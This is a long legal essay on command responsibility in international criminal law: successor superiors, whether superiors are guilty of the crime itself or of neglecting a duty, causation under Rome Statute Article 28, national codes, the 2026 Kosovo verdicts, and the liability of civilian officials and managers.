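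Amann went further in the title of her 2019 essay, describing the doctrine as "ordered to stand down". That overstates the change in the law, because all the elements of command responsibility remain in place and even the dissenters could accept most of what the majority wrote about a commander's duty. It is closer to the truth about the practical effect, because a commander can now point to inquiries with poor results and require the prosecutors to show that he knew how poor they were.

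A defender of the ruling can answer that a commander needs some assurance that acting will count in his favor. If a court can compare any imperfect response with a list of everything else he might have done, he gains little by ordering an inquiry. The majority met that concern by requiring judges to say concretely which measures were missing, but it could have done so equally well while ordering a new trial instead of acquitting.

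*New Court, Same Division*, an article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, treats the case as evidence that decades of judgments and scholarship have not settled the doctrine. The judges disagreed about the doctrine's nature, what knowledge it requires and whether it requires causation, so the ruling is an uncertain guide for later courts. ICC judges may follow earlier decisions but do not have to, and the Appeals Chamber has said that it departs from its own only for "convincing reasons". The general standard for measures is the safest part to rely on because no judge rejected it. The new approach to reviewing evidence had three votes and departed from the court's previous practice.

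Prosecutors preparing a case against a superior would still be unwise to ignore the parts of the judgment that only three judges supported. They would need to list the individual crimes in the charges from the start, name the measures they say the superior should have taken, and collect evidence of what he knew about the failings of any inquiry he ordered.

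## Is a new commander answerable for crimes committed before taking command?

In January soldiers shoot a group of prisoners. In April a new commander takes over the unit, learns of the shooting and does nothing. He could not have prevented it, but he could still have the killers arrested. Lawyers call him a successor superior. In July 2003 the ICTY's appeal judges ruled by three votes to two that such a commander does not bear command responsibility for crimes committed before he took command. Judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone later took the opposite view, while the Rome Statute's wording favours the ICTY's.

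### The brigade Kubura took over

The question arose before the trial of General Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura. Kubura became acting commander of the 7th Muslim Mountain Brigade on 1 April 1993. According to the ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003), prosecutors charged him over killings, destruction and plunder at Dusina that January, and over cruel treatment at the Zenica Music School, which allegedly began in January and continued under his command. They said he had a duty to punish the perpetrators once he took command.

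According to the ICTY's 2008 appeal judgment, Kubura had joined the brigade's staff in December 1992 as an assistant chief of staff. But the prosecutors based these charges on his duties as commander, so his lawyers argued that he could not answer for crimes that ended before he took command on 1 April 1993. The trial judges unanimously rejected this argument, and the defence appealed.

### Civil wars and new commanders

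The appeal judges also had to decide whether command responsibility applies in civil wars, and all five agreed that it does. The defence relied on the fact that Additional Protocol II, the treaty on civil wars, does not mention it. The judges answered that Protocol I had only written down an existing customary rule, so the omission from Protocol II did not show that the rule excluded civil wars. The law on civil wars assumes that the fighters belong to organised forces. An organised force needs a responsible command, and command responsibility is how international law enforces that requirement. The judges conceded that most states had not enacted such a rule for civil wars in their own law, but thought this did not matter because states had accepted at the international level that it applies. They also held that an established customary principle can govern a new situation that "reasonably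 falls within" it.

The three judges in the majority found no state practice of holding new commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took command. They also saw signs against such responsibility. Article 86 of Protocol I refers to a subordinate who "was committing or was going to commit" a breach, and similar words appear in the Rome Statute and a 1996 draft code by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Article 87 of Protocol I does cover subordinates who "have committed" a breach, but the majority set it aside because it lays down obligations for states. In their view, a commander's duty to punish covers only crimes committed during his time in command. They accepted that "reasonable minds" could differ, but held that a court must acquit when it doubts whether something was a crime at the time.

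Hunt (2003), in *Separate and Partially Dissenting Opinion of Judge David Hunt*, objected that the two halves of the decision used different tests. For civil wars, the judges had asked whether the situation reasonably fell within an established principle, but for new commanders the majority required proof that custom already covered that precise case. He wrote that under the majority's approach, no customary principle could ever apply to a new situation.

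The majority replied that applying a principle is different from stretching it. The reply has some merit, because in a civil war the soldier is still the commander's subordinate when he commits the crime, whereas Kubura did not command the brigade in January. But that difference matters only if the duty to punish depends on having been in command at the time, which was the point in dispute. Hunt's objection is therefore strong. It shows that the majority held the prosecutors to a stricter standard on new commanders than on civil wars, though it does not prove that custom covered new commanders.

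### What the duty to punish is for

The other dissenter, Shahabuddeen, reasoned from the purpose of the duty to punish. In *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, he argued that this duty can only arise after a crime, so it makes little sense to ask whether the commander could have prevented it. The tribunal's Statute covers a superior who learns that a subordinate "had done" the act. On this reading, the superior must have control over the soldier when he discovers the crime, as he does in April.

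Shahabuddeen also thought the duty protected future victims. If a new commander ignores a massacre, his soldiers may take that as encouragement to commit another.

Hunt looked to the American military manual of 1956 and the British one of 1958, which both make a commander responsible if troops "subject to his control" have committed a war crime and he fails to act. Neither limits this to crimes committed since he took command. Hunt suggested that the manuals do not mention new commanders because their duty is so obvious. He wrote that no officer would believe he could ignore a massacre because it happened the week before he took over.

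That may be true of most officers, but it is a guess about why the manuals are silent. The people who wrote them may never have considered the question. The majority in turn relied on the Nuremberg judgment against General Kuntze, who had stood in for Field Marshal List. It convicted Kuntze of failing to stop killings after he took over and did not hold him responsible for earlier ones. Hunt replied that the prosecutors had charged Kuntze with taking part in the killings, not with failing to punish them, so the judges had no reason to discuss his duty to punish. Shahabuddeen found a remark in the judgment that Kuntze "is not chargeable with" what one division did before it came under his command, but he discounted it for the same reason, and neither side had a precedent.

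### The Orić appeal

Five years later, the appeal judges faced the same disagreement. Naser Orić had led Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica while Serb forces besieged the town. In September and October 1992, the military police held Serb prisoners at the town's police station, where one was murdered and others suffered cruel treatment. The trial judges found that Orić had effective control over the military police only from 27 November. In 2006 they wrote that it "should be immaterial" whether a superior had control when the crime took place, but they followed the 2003 ruling because it was binding on them.

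In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Naser Orić* (2008), prosecutors asked the appeal judges to abandon the 2003 ruling. Three of the five judges declined to reconsider it because doing so could not change the result. The only military policeman the trial judges had identified in connection with the autumn crimes was the military police commander, Mirzet Halilović. He lost that post five days before Orić gained control, and no evidence showed that he had stayed in the unit. Orić therefore had no known offender under him to punish, whatever the law required.

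Judges Liu Daqun and Wolfgang Schomburg disagreed with that refusal and thought the ruling was wrong. Liu showed that the 2003 majority had quoted only half a sentence from the Čelebići appeal to support its view that Article 86 alone defines the offence. The other half said that Article 87 "interprets" Article 86 on the duties of commanders. This omission weakens the majority's reason for setting Article 87 aside, although Article 87 sets out what states must require of their officers without making it a crime for an officer to fail to do it.

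Shahabuddeen also sat on this panel and still disagreed with the ruling, so three of the five judges believed it was mistaken. He counted fourteen ICTY judges who had rejected its view at some point. He nevertheless voted to uphold it, because he thought that a judge should be slow to help overturn a decision from which he had dissented, and that a reversal should wait for "a more solid majority". He also noted that if this panel overturned the ruling, a later one could restore it.

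His restraint is understandable in a court where the outcome could depend on which judges were sitting. But it left trial judges bound by a rule that most of the appeal panel thought wrong. The panel overturned Orić's conviction on separate charges, because the trial judges had never decided whether his subordinate was criminally responsible or whether Orić knew what the subordinate had done. *Unravelling the Confusion Concerning Successor Superior Responsibility in the ICTY Jurisprudence* (2010) describes the tribunal's case law on superiors as "stifled by division and uncertainty".

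### Sierra Leone and the Rome Statute

In 2009 trial judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which tried crimes from that country's civil war, departed from the ICTY's ruling. In the case against three leaders of the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel group, they held that customary law makes a superior liable for failing to punish crimes committed before he gained control. As Liu had pointed out, the Special Court's Statute uses the same words as the ICTY's about a subordinate who "had done so".

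Article 28 of the Rome Statute gives the ICC's judges less room to reach that result. The crimes must be "committed by forces under" the commander's effective control, and they must result from his failure to exercise control properly. He must have known, or should have known, that the forces "were committing or about to commit" them. The newcomer in April meets none of these conditions on their most natural reading. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case said that a commander must have had control at least when the crimes were about to be committed.

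Read literally, however, the last condition also seems to excuse a commander who was in post throughout but learned of the crime only after it was over, as Shahabuddeen noticed. Nobody wants that result, and the duty to submit crimes to the authorities for investigation would then rarely apply, because it mostly concerns crimes already committed. Judges could rely on that duty to convict this commander. To convict the newcomer, they would also have to get around the words about forces under his control, which is much harder.

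Hunt argued that Article 28 was in any case poor evidence of customary law in 1993. Its drafters adopted it five years later, and their own working group called it the product of "quite delicate compromises". This answers the 2003 majority well, but it does not help a prosecutor at the ICC, where the judges must apply the Statute first.

### When the old commander is gone

The dissenters mainly worried that no superior would answer for failing to punish the killers. If a shell kills the old commander the day after the shooting, he had no time to act, and his successor has no duty that a court can enforce. If the old commander is transferred in February and the first report arrives in May, he is no longer in charge by the time he could have learned of the crime. Shahabuddeen wrote that such crimes could fall "between two stools", and Hunt called the result a "gaping hole" in the protection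 of victims.

The gap is real, but narrower than that phrase suggests. The soldiers who shot the prisoners remain guilty, although Hunt is right that prosecutors often cannot identify or catch them. Officers higher up may also have held their posts throughout. Hadžihasanović, for example, commanded the corps that included Kubura's brigade in both January and April 1993. If he had effective control and reason to know of the killings, the change of brigade commander would not have changed his own duty to punish.

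A new commander who does nothing about earlier crimes also risks liability for later ones. According to the IRMCT extracts from the 2008 appeal, a known and unpunished crime can be alarming enough to put a superior on notice of similar crimes. If the same soldiers shoot more prisoners in June, the new commander may well be liable for those killings, and his failure to act in April will be part of the evidence.

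The rule still does not cover cases in which the soldiers never kill again, or in which the report reaches only the new commander and he suppresses it. The second case is more troubling, because the new commander may then be the only person with both the knowledge and the power to act. An army could also exploit the rule by replacing a unit's commander after every massacre, before the reports come in.

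### Is it fair to the newcomer?

The defence argued that the dissenters' rule would reach much too far, because a superior could become a criminal by taking command of a soldier who had committed a war crime months or years earlier. It seems especially harsh to hold someone responsible for a murder that happened when they were in another town and had never met the killers.

The objection that a new commander could not have stopped the crime would also excuse some commanders who were already in post. A commander who is in hospital when his men shoot prisoners may have been equally unable to stop them, yet the ICTY would convict him for failing to punish if he learned of it on his return and did nothing. As Shahabuddeen observed, a failure to punish can never have caused the crime, whoever was in command. The remaining difference is that the man in hospital was responsible for the unit's discipline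 before the crime. That may make him more blameworthy, but prosecutors do not have to prove that he neglected it.

The fairness objection is more convincing when applied to knowledge and time. It is reasonable to expect a new commander to report a massacre described in a file on his desk, but much less reasonable to expect him to work out from rumours what each of his soldiers did in earlier units. Yet the dissenters would have convicted a newcomer who merely had reason to know of the crimes. Shahabuddeen suggested that judges could halt a trial if the passage of time or rapid turnover of officers had made it unfair. That protects a defendant who can no longer find witnesses, but it does not tell a commander how far back he has to look.

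### A separate offence

Hadžihasanović's own lawyers told the trial judges that a commander "cannot turn a blind eye" to a crime committed before he arrived, and that he might be guilty of "an offence", though not under command responsibility. Shahabuddeen asked what offence this could be, since the lawyers had named none. He thought they had reluctantly conceded the prosecutors' point.

The idea deserves more credit than he gave it. Lawmakers could create a crime of knowingly failing to report or punish a subordinate's war crime, whenever the subordinate committed it. A court would then convict and sentence the new commander only for what he did in April, without linking him to the January murders. The offence could require actual knowledge, like Article 87 of Protocol I, which covers a commander who "is aware" of a breach, so he would not have to investigate every soldier's past. A separate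 offence would also avoid the wider dispute over whether command responsibility makes a superior guilty of the underlying crime.

Judges could not have made this change themselves. If an ICTY chamber had created such an offence in 2003, it would have faced the same objection, that it was punishing people under rules made after the fact. States can add the offence to their own criminal codes or amend the Rome Statute to include it, but it would apply only to failures that occur after the change.

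A lesser offence could also become the usual charge even against commanders who were in post when the crimes took place. Captain Goldman's dereliction case, which ended in a reprimand and a small loss of pay, illustrates this risk. A separate offence would need penalties heavy enough to make new commanders look into earlier crimes, and prosecutors would have to reserve it for people who were not in command when the crimes happened.

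## Is the superior guilty of the crime itself or of neglecting a duty?

Courts have answered both ways. ICTY judges wrote that a superior answers for his own failure and not for his subordinates' crimes, while the Rome Statute makes him "criminally responsible for crimes" that they commit. Suppose a guard beats a prisoner to death after the camp colonel received a warning and did nothing. One legal system might convict the colonel of murder and another of failing to prevent it. The choice affects what prosecutors must prove, what the public thinks he did, and sometimes how long he spends in prison.

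### Four accounts of the superior's guilt

If command responsibility is a form of participation, the colonel is a party to the killing, much as an aider is, except that he contributes by doing nothing. The best support for this account is the wording of Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The article's place among the Statute's general rules on responsibility, rather than in its list of crimes, also supports it. The trial judges who convicted Bemba in 2016 called command responsibility a mode of liability, although they distinguished it from committing a crime oneself. According to the ICC's appeal judgment, they convicted him of murder, rape and pillaging, not of failing to control his troops.

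If command responsibility is a dereliction offence, the colonel is guilty of a separate and usually lesser wrong. ICTY appeal judges came close to this view in September 2003, in the case of the prison warden Milorad Krnojelac. They wrote that "an accused is not charged with the crimes of his subordinates" but with failing in his duty to exercise control. Two months earlier, Judge Shahabuddeen had written that command responsibility does not make a commander a party to someone else's crime. The tribunal's Statute had no separate crime of neglect, so its judges still entered such convictions under the counts for murder, torture or plunder.

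Kai Ambos, a German criminal lawyer, argued in 2002 that Article 28 creates a genuine offence of omission. One of his reasons was that a military commander can be liable for negligence, while his soldiers must have acted intentionally. It is hard to see how a commander could be a party to a deliberate murder through negligence, though he could clearly be negligent in supervising the soldiers who committed it.

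A third group of judges and scholars has tried to avoid the choice. In November 2005 the ICTY judges who tried Sefer Halilović, a senior Bosnian army officer, held that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act and does not share his subordinates' responsibility, but that he is held responsible because of their crimes and in proportion to the gravity of those crimes. Lawyers call this liability *sui generis* (of its own kind). The judges acquitted Halilović because the prosecutors had not proved effective control, so this reasoning did not decide his case. Guénaël Mettraux, one of his lawyers, later defended a similar view in *The Law of Command Responsibility* (2009).

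In *How Command Responsibility Got So Complicated* (2012), the Canadian scholar Darryl Robinson argues that judges resorted to the phrase "of its own kind" when they could not reconcile their rules with the principle that people answer only for crimes to which they contributed. He has a point, since the phrase distinguishes the colonel's guilt from other kinds without defining it. But the Halilović judges did go further, by tying the gravity of the commander's wrong to the gravity of his subordinates' crimes without making him guilty of those crimes.

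On the remaining account, a superior who fails to prevent a crime takes part in it, while one who only fails to punish it is guilty of neglecting a duty. The Dutch scholar Elies van Sliedregt argued for a division of this kind in 2009. The Hadžihasanović appeal judges called the two failures "legally distinct" in a passage reproduced by the IRMCT, but they were explaining what a superior must know and when, and did not say that the failures produce different kinds of guilt.

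### Can doing nothing cause a crime?

Someone who takes part in a crime normally contributes to it, so the participation account needs some link between the colonel's inaction and the beating. The usual test is whether the result would have happened without the person's conduct. This works well when a driver runs a red light, but less well for an omission, because the court has to imagine what would have happened if the colonel had acted.

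The Čelebići trial judges decided in 1998 that prosecutors did not have to prove that a superior's failure to act caused the subordinates' crimes. They acknowledged that causation is central to criminal law but found no sign that earlier courts had made it a separate condition of a superior's guilt. In 2004 the ICTY's appeal judges agreed in the Blaškić case that prosecutors need not prove causation in every case.

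The Rome Statute reopened the question, because under Article 28 the crimes must occur "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case read this as requiring only that his failure had increased the risk of the crimes. In 2016 the trial judges said that the condition was clearly met if proper control would have prevented the crimes, but that the law did not require that much. In separate opinions, trial judge Sylvia Steiner required a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crime or changed how the perpetrators committed it, and her colleague Kuniko Ozaki asked whether the crimes were a foreseeable consequence of the failure.

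The tests can give different results. Suppose a guard is certain to beat a prisoner on an unsupervised night shift, but an officer's presence would cut the chance to one in ten. A colonel who assigns no officer has increased the risk, and proper control would very probably have prevented the beating. Now suppose the guards are so hostile that an officer's presence would cut the chance only to eight in ten. The colonel has still increased the risk, and he could have foreseen the beating, but it would probably have happened anyway. He would not be liable under Steiner's test, but the 2009 judges would hold him responsible.

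Before the appeal hearing in January 2018, Bemba's lawyers argued that Article 28 requires causation, and the prosecutors argued that it does not. The appeal judges asked both sides which test would apply if it did, and whether causation was a separate question from whether the superior had taken necessary and reasonable measures. Ambos appeared for Bemba at that hearing. The majority acquitted Bemba on other grounds and did not decide whether causation is required. In their separate opinions, Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison wrote that it is not. Judge Eboe-Osuji, who had also voted to acquit, thought that it is, as did the two dissenters, who preferred the high-probability test. Three of the five appeal judges therefore thought that Article 28 requires causation, but their views do not bind later judges.

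The overlap between effective control and causation that the appeal judges asked about does exist. If a court finds that the colonel had effective control, and that one officer on the night shift would have stopped the beatings, it has already found most of what any causal test requires. The words "as a result of" matter more when a distant commander could have slowed his troops' looting spree but not stopped it.

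### The failure that comes too late

A colonel who first learns in March of beatings committed in February cannot have caused them by failing to punish the guards. The Čelebići judges concluded that, since the law clearly punished superiors for that failure, the doctrine could not require causation.

Robinson argues that if a failure to punish cannot contribute to a past crime, the judges should have concluded that it cannot make the superior a party to that crime. It can still make him a party to later crimes if it encourages them. On this view, a colonel who ignores beatings in February can share responsibility for beatings in April if his inaction encouraged them.

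The 2009 judges did not follow Robinson. They held that the causal requirement applies only to the duty to prevent crimes, so a commander who learned of a murder afterwards and hid it could still be responsible for the murder without having contributed to it. This is hard to reconcile with Article 28, where the words "as a result of" come before all the duties and apply to each. Mettraux proposed requiring a causal link between the superior's failure and the killers' impunity instead. This requirement is sensible, because a colonel who files no report does no harm if the military prosecutor already has the killers' names. But impunity is a different result from murder, so a superior who causes it commits a different wrong.

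The split account handles these cases best. It holds the colonel responsible for the April beatings, which he could have stopped, and for concealing the February beatings, which he could not have stopped. It would also cover superiors who take command after the crimes. Its weakness is that the international statutes attach a single form of responsibility to both failing to prevent crimes and failing to punish them.

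### What goes on the record

The distinction matters most for genocide, because a person commits it only with the intent to destroy a protected group. In the case of Ferdinand Nahimana, who helped to run the Rwandan radio station RTLM, the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges held that a superior need not share the perpetrator's intent. They added that his subordinates need not have killed anyone. It was enough that the station's journalists had committed a crime listed in the tribunal's Statute, such as direct and public incitement to genocide. On the same reasoning, an administrator who ignored alarming reports out of indifference could be convicted under the heading of genocide.

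Defenders of the participation account can answer that a milder label may also mislead. A general who knows that his battalion will shoot four hundred villagers in the morning, and does not try to stop it, has done something much worse than neglect an administrative duty. Calling his offence "breach of supervisory duty" would insult the villagers' families. But Article 28 covers him and the careless officer in the same words, so any single label will be too mild for the general or too harsh for the careless officer.

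### Two years or thirty

Whether courts treat the offence as the crime itself or as neglect of a duty predicts the sentence less well than might be expected. The trial judges in the Hadžihasanović case said that the special nature of a superior's responsibility could justify lighter sentences than those for people who had taken part in crimes. But the appeal judges rejected Hadžihasanović's argument that the gravity of his subordinates' crimes was not an essential consideration in sentencing. The table shows the outcomes for five people sentenced as superiors.

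| Superior | Subordinates' crimes | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Amir Kubura (ICTY) | Plunder | 2 years, after 2½ at trial |
| Enver Hadžihasanović (ICTY) | Cruel treatment of prisoners | 3½ years, after 5 at trial |
| Pavle Strugar (ICTY) | Shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town | 7½ years, after 8 at trial |
| Jean-Pierre Bemba (ICC) | Murder, rape, pillaging | 18 years, then acquitted on appeal |
| Ferdinand Nahimana (ICTR) | Incitement to genocide, persecution | 30 years, after life at trial |

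The gap between Kubura's and Bemba's sentences does not prove that the ICTY and the ICC held different theories, because Kubura's soldiers stole property while Bemba's raped civilians. The same appeals system gave Kubura two years and Nahimana 30, even though the appeal judges had overturned Nahimana's convictions for direct participation and left only his responsibility as a superior. What the superior knew and how terrible the crimes were seem to have affected the sentences more than the theory did.

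The two accounts give judges different starting points for sentencing. Under the participation account, judges start with the sentence for rape and ask whether the commander deserves less because he did not commit it. Under the dereliction account, they start with his neglect and ask how much worse the rapes made it. A careful judge might reach the same sentence either way, but a legislature can prevent this by setting a maximum penalty for neglect.

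### What national codes do

Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law of 2002 distinguishes failing to prevent a crime from failing to report it, and knowing superiors from careless ones. A superior who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime receives the same punishment as the perpetrator. A superior who fails to supervise properly, when he could have recognised and prevented the coming crime, commits a lesser offence, as does one who fails to report a subordinate's crime to the authorities.

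Canada's Crimes Against Humanity and War Crimes Act of 2000 makes breach of responsibility a separate offence. It keeps the Rome Statute's requirement that the crime result from a failure of control, but replaces "should have known" with criminal negligence in failing to know. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, so a separate offence can still be a serious one.

| What the colonel did | Germany | Canada |
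|---|---|---|
| Knew of a coming murder and let it happen | Same punishment as the murderer | Breach of responsibility, up to life |
| Supervised carelessly and missed a murder he could have foreseen | Up to three years | Breach of responsibility if he was criminally negligent, up to life |
| Learned of the murder afterwards and reported nothing | Up to five years | Doubtful, because the Act refers to crimes under way or about to happen |

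The German scheme resolves Ambos's objection to careless participation in murder. Its reporting offence does not require that the superior caused anything, and the wording does not obviously exclude a new commander. The scheme's weakness is the three-year maximum for negligence, which seems low for an officer whose laziness led to hundreds of deaths.

In October 2024, shortly after Ukraine ratified the Rome Statute, its parliament added Article 31-1 to the Criminal Code, which makes military commanders and other superiors responsible for their subordinates' international crimes. By placing it directly after the articles on complicity, parliament treated the superior as a party to the crime. Ukrainian courts will therefore have to consider how a commander can be a party to a crime he learned of only afterwards, a question the ICC has not settled.

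### When the superior also took part

Many superiors on trial did more than fail to act. If a court finds that a commander both ordered a massacre and failed to punish it, the ICTY's rule since the Blaškić appeal has been to convict him only for ordering it and to treat his position as a superior as an aggravating factor in the sentence. This rule fits the participation account best. If failing to punish were a separate offence, a court could convict him of both, as it can convict a burglar of burglary and of threatening a witness.

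Command responsibility can then cover crimes that the other charges do not. The ICTY trial judges convicted Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, of genocide at Srebrenica as a member of a common plan to kill the town's men and boys. Because they found that he had joined the plan only on the evening of 13 July 1995, they convicted him for the earlier killings as a superior who had failed to punish the killers. According to ICC Forum, he issued one order, which the judges dismissed as a response to international pressure rather than a genuine attempt to find out what had happened.

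Prosecutors at the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a court in The Hague that tries former members of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), have used command responsibility and joint criminal enterprise together. Humanitarian Law Center Kosovo's *Individual criminal liability under the forms of command responsibility* lists both as the forms of liability they relied on in the three indictments, against six people, that they had filed by December 2021. The judges convicted the first of these defendants, the KLA commander Salih Mustafa, without relying on his rank. According to International Crimes Database's *Judgment in the Case of Salih Mustafa*, they found that he had personally tortured at least two detainees, and that he and his men shared a common purpose in the detention, the torture and one murder. His sentence was reduced from 26 years to 22 and then to 15.

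The trial in the larger case ended on 16 September 2026, when the judges convicted Hashim Thaçi, Kosovo's former president, and three other KLA leaders. The judges held them responsible for the arbitrary detention of 385 people, the torture of 303, the cruel treatment of 49 and the murder of 96. They acquitted all four of crimes against humanity. According to the court's press release, *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (Kosovo Specialist Chambers, 2026), the convictions were based on a common criminal purpose of targeting the KLA's perceived opponents. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the judges found the four had pursued this purpose through detention sites, military police, intelligence structures and special units.

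Several of the contributions the court describes look like failures of command. Thaçi contributed to "a policy of impunity" for the perpetrators and personally took part in arrests and one murder. Rexhep Selimi, the KLA's inspector general, failed to ensure that the KLA obeyed the law of war and tolerated serious violations. He had less authority than the others, which might have led to his acquittal on a charge of command responsibility. He could be guilty as a member of a common plan without such authority, and he received the shortest sentence, 13 years.

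A failure to punish can contribute to a crime if it is promised in advance. A colonel who merely fails to punish a beating has no effect on that beating. But if he agrees beforehand that guards who beat prisoners will go unpunished, the promise helps to bring the beatings about. Prosecutors must then prove that he shared the guards' purpose, which is far more than proving that he "had reason to know" of the beatings.

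ABC Color's *El expresidente de Kosovo Hashim Thaci, condenado a 25 años* (2026) reports that the judges gave Thaçi 23 years for murder, 20 for torture, 15 for arbitrary detention and 4 for cruel treatment, and combined these into a single sentence of 25 years. Jakup Krasniqi also received 25 years and Kadri Veseli 18.

None of this establishes what the judges decided about superior responsibility. The press release is not the ruling, and the presiding judge, Charles Smith, told the courtroom that his spoken summary was "not part of the Judgment", according to E-International Relations' *Changing the Rules Midway*. The prosecutors had made arguments about the men's power as well as their purpose. Prishtina Insight quotes one of them, Halling, as saying that Veseli's alleged absence from Kosovo "does not change the situation", because he could exercise his powers from anywhere. Mettraux, who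 had defended Halilović, sat on the panel, so lawyers will read its reasoning on superiors with particular interest.

The verdict is not final. Trampe and Stephan (2026), in *Flawed, but Forward*, welcome it as a step towards accountability but criticise the judges' "expansive interpretation of joint criminal enterprise". If the appeal judges agree and narrow the common plan, the prosecutors may need to argue instead that the four men failed as superiors to prevent or punish the crimes. They would then have to prove effective control over the perpetrators of each crime, which would be hardest in Selimi's case.

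## When are ministers, officials and company managers liable?

Civilian superiors, like military commanders, bear command responsibility only if they have effective control over the people who commit the crimes. Civilians have such control less often. A minister may have great influence over a general but no power to dismiss him, and a factory director can dismiss a worker but cannot detain him. The Rome Statute also gives civilian superiors two protections that military commanders do not have.

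### A foreign minister who accepted assurances

Koki Hirota was Japan's foreign minister when Japanese troops took Nanking in December 1937. According to the Tokyo judgment, reproduced in Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator had effective authority and control over the subordinates*, he received reports of the atrocities at once and raised them with the War Ministry. The ministry assured him that they would stop, but reports kept coming in for at least a month. The judges found that he should have insisted in cabinet on immediate action, and called his inaction "criminal negligence". They also convicted him over Japan's aggressive wars, and sentenced him to death.

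Bert Röling, the Dutch judge, dissented and would have acquitted Hirota. He thought courts should be very careful about holding civilian officials responsible for how an army behaves in the field. Hirota knew about the crimes, so the doubt is whether he had enough power over the army. The majority did not find that he could give orders to a soldier or have one punished. They relied on his ability to raise the matter in cabinet, and did not say whether the army would have obeyed the cabinet.

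The Tokyo tribunal's judges were equally demanding of Mamoru Shigemitsu, a later foreign minister, who suspected that Japan was mistreating prisoners of war. They held that he should have pressed the matter, "if necessary to the point of resigning". Resigning would not in itself have improved the prisoners' conditions.

Nuremberg judges held officials like these liable under the "consenting part" category in their occupation law. Heller (2011) shows in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law* that several tribunals convicted people who knew of a crime and had enough standing to object but said nothing. One was Hermann Schmitz, who chaired the board of the chemical company IG Farben, knew of its plan to join in plundering the French dyestuffs industry and was "in a position to influence policy". None of those convicted this way had effective control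 over the perpetrators. Hirota's conviction fits this category better than command responsibility, but neither the Rome Statute nor the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals include the category.

### Managers and forced labour

Nuremberg judges convicted managers for failing to control subordinates, but the clearest cases involved the SS. Karl Mummenthey ran German Earth and Stone Works, an SS company that used concentration camp prisoners. The camp commanders were also the directors of his plants. Mummenthey called himself a private businessman, but the judges held that he was an SS officer with "military power of command" who could have done something about the abuses. His superior, Oswald Pohl, argued that he had only "formal" control over the office that ran the camps, because it still took orders from Himmler. The judges found that he had exercised substantial control in practice.

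Private industrialists were harder to convict on this basis. In the Krupp case, the judges held that a seat on the arms maker's board did not prove guilt. In the Farben case, prosecutors had to show that each director had taken part in a crime, or had known of it and approved it. The judges who tried the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and his colleagues found only isolated cases of ill-treatment in their plants, which went against management policy. The best precedent for a private manager's duty remains the case of the Roechling manager who had appointed the head of the works police.

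Government officials also escaped conviction if their authority existed only on paper. Heller cites Gustav Adolf Steengracht von Moyland, a senior official in the German Foreign Office whose subordinate in Denmark, Werner Best, took part in deporting the country's Jews. The judges acquitted Steengracht on this charge because Best might have been acting on orders from Hitler and Himmler that Steengracht could not override. The same reasoning would have given Hirota a good defence.

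Heller doubts that command responsibility existed in international law during the war. If it did not, these convictions are open to the charge of retroactive punishment. They are still useful evidence of what judges thought civilian control looked like.

### A tea factory, two prefects and a radio station

The Rwanda tribunal tried more civilians, because officials and businessmen had helped to organise the 1994 genocide.

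Alfred Musema directed the state-owned Gisovu Tea Factory. Some of his employees were among the attackers who killed Tutsi on Gitwa Hill on 26 April 1994. The trial judges held him responsible as their superior mainly because he had the power to hire and dismiss them. He could have dismissed the killers or threatened to, and he could have stopped attackers from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms. The judges did not find that he controlled the villagers who joined the attacks, although many saw him as a figure of authority. Musema was at the attack sites, so the judges readily found that he knew of the crimes. They sentenced him to life in prison.

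Effective control requires only the ability to prevent *or* punish, and dismissal is a punishment, even if the threat of losing a job at a tea factory might not have stopped a man who was taking part in a massacre. The judges did not explain whether so mild a penalty is enough for mass murder. They did not need to, because they also convicted Musema for his own part in the attacks.

Clément Kayishema was the prefect, or regional governor, of Kibuye. At his 1999 trial, the judges relied on his legal authority over the mayors and their police, and on evidence that he had led attackers at the massacre sites, including some who were not his formal subordinates. They also accepted influence as enough for liability, a view the ICTY's appeal judges later rejected. His life sentence still stood because he had also directed killings.

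Emmanuel Bagambiki was also a prefect, in Cyangugu. The judges found that he could call in the gendarmes, Rwanda's national police, but not that he controlled them once they had deployed. He did have effective control over one mayor and that mayor's police, because he assessed mayors every year and could sanction them. An official can therefore be a superior to some of the people he sends to a massacre site and not to others. The judges acquitted Bagambiki.

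In the media case, the trial judges found that Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had controlled the radio station RTLM through its steering committee, which acted as a board. They managed its money and represented it in public. The strongest evidence against Nahimana was that, during the genocide, French officials complained about broadcasts attacking the United Nations force, and the attacks stopped after he intervened. If he could stop those attacks, he could also have tried to stop the journalists' calls to kill Tutsi. The appeal judges upheld his responsibility for the broadcasts after 6 April 1994, but overturned Barayagwiza's because the evidence did not show that he still had effective control by then.

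In the case of Hormisdas Nsengimana, a priest who ran a secondary school, the judges found that his title and some disciplinary power were not enough to prove effective control over the staff or students. He could reprimand employees and suspend contract workers, and he had once suspended five students over machetes found under their mattresses.

### Similar control, but by what means?

The ICTY's trial judges in the Čelebići case wrote in 1998 that the doctrine covers civilians only if their control over subordinates is "similar" to that of military commanders. Other judges later disagreed about in what respect that control had to be similar.

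In 2001 the Rwanda tribunal's trial judges took a strict view in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, the mayor of Mabanza. They looked for the outward signs of formal authority, such as a chain of command, a habit of issuing and obeying orders, and an expectation that disobedience would be disciplined. They thought these signs distinguished a civilian superior from "mere rabble-rousers". They acquitted him, partly because they found no "military-style command" over the commune's employees.

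The appeal judges held in 2002 that this was an error of law. The control must be of the same *degree*, namely effective control, but need not be of the same *nature*. The error did not change the result, and Bagilishema remained acquitted.

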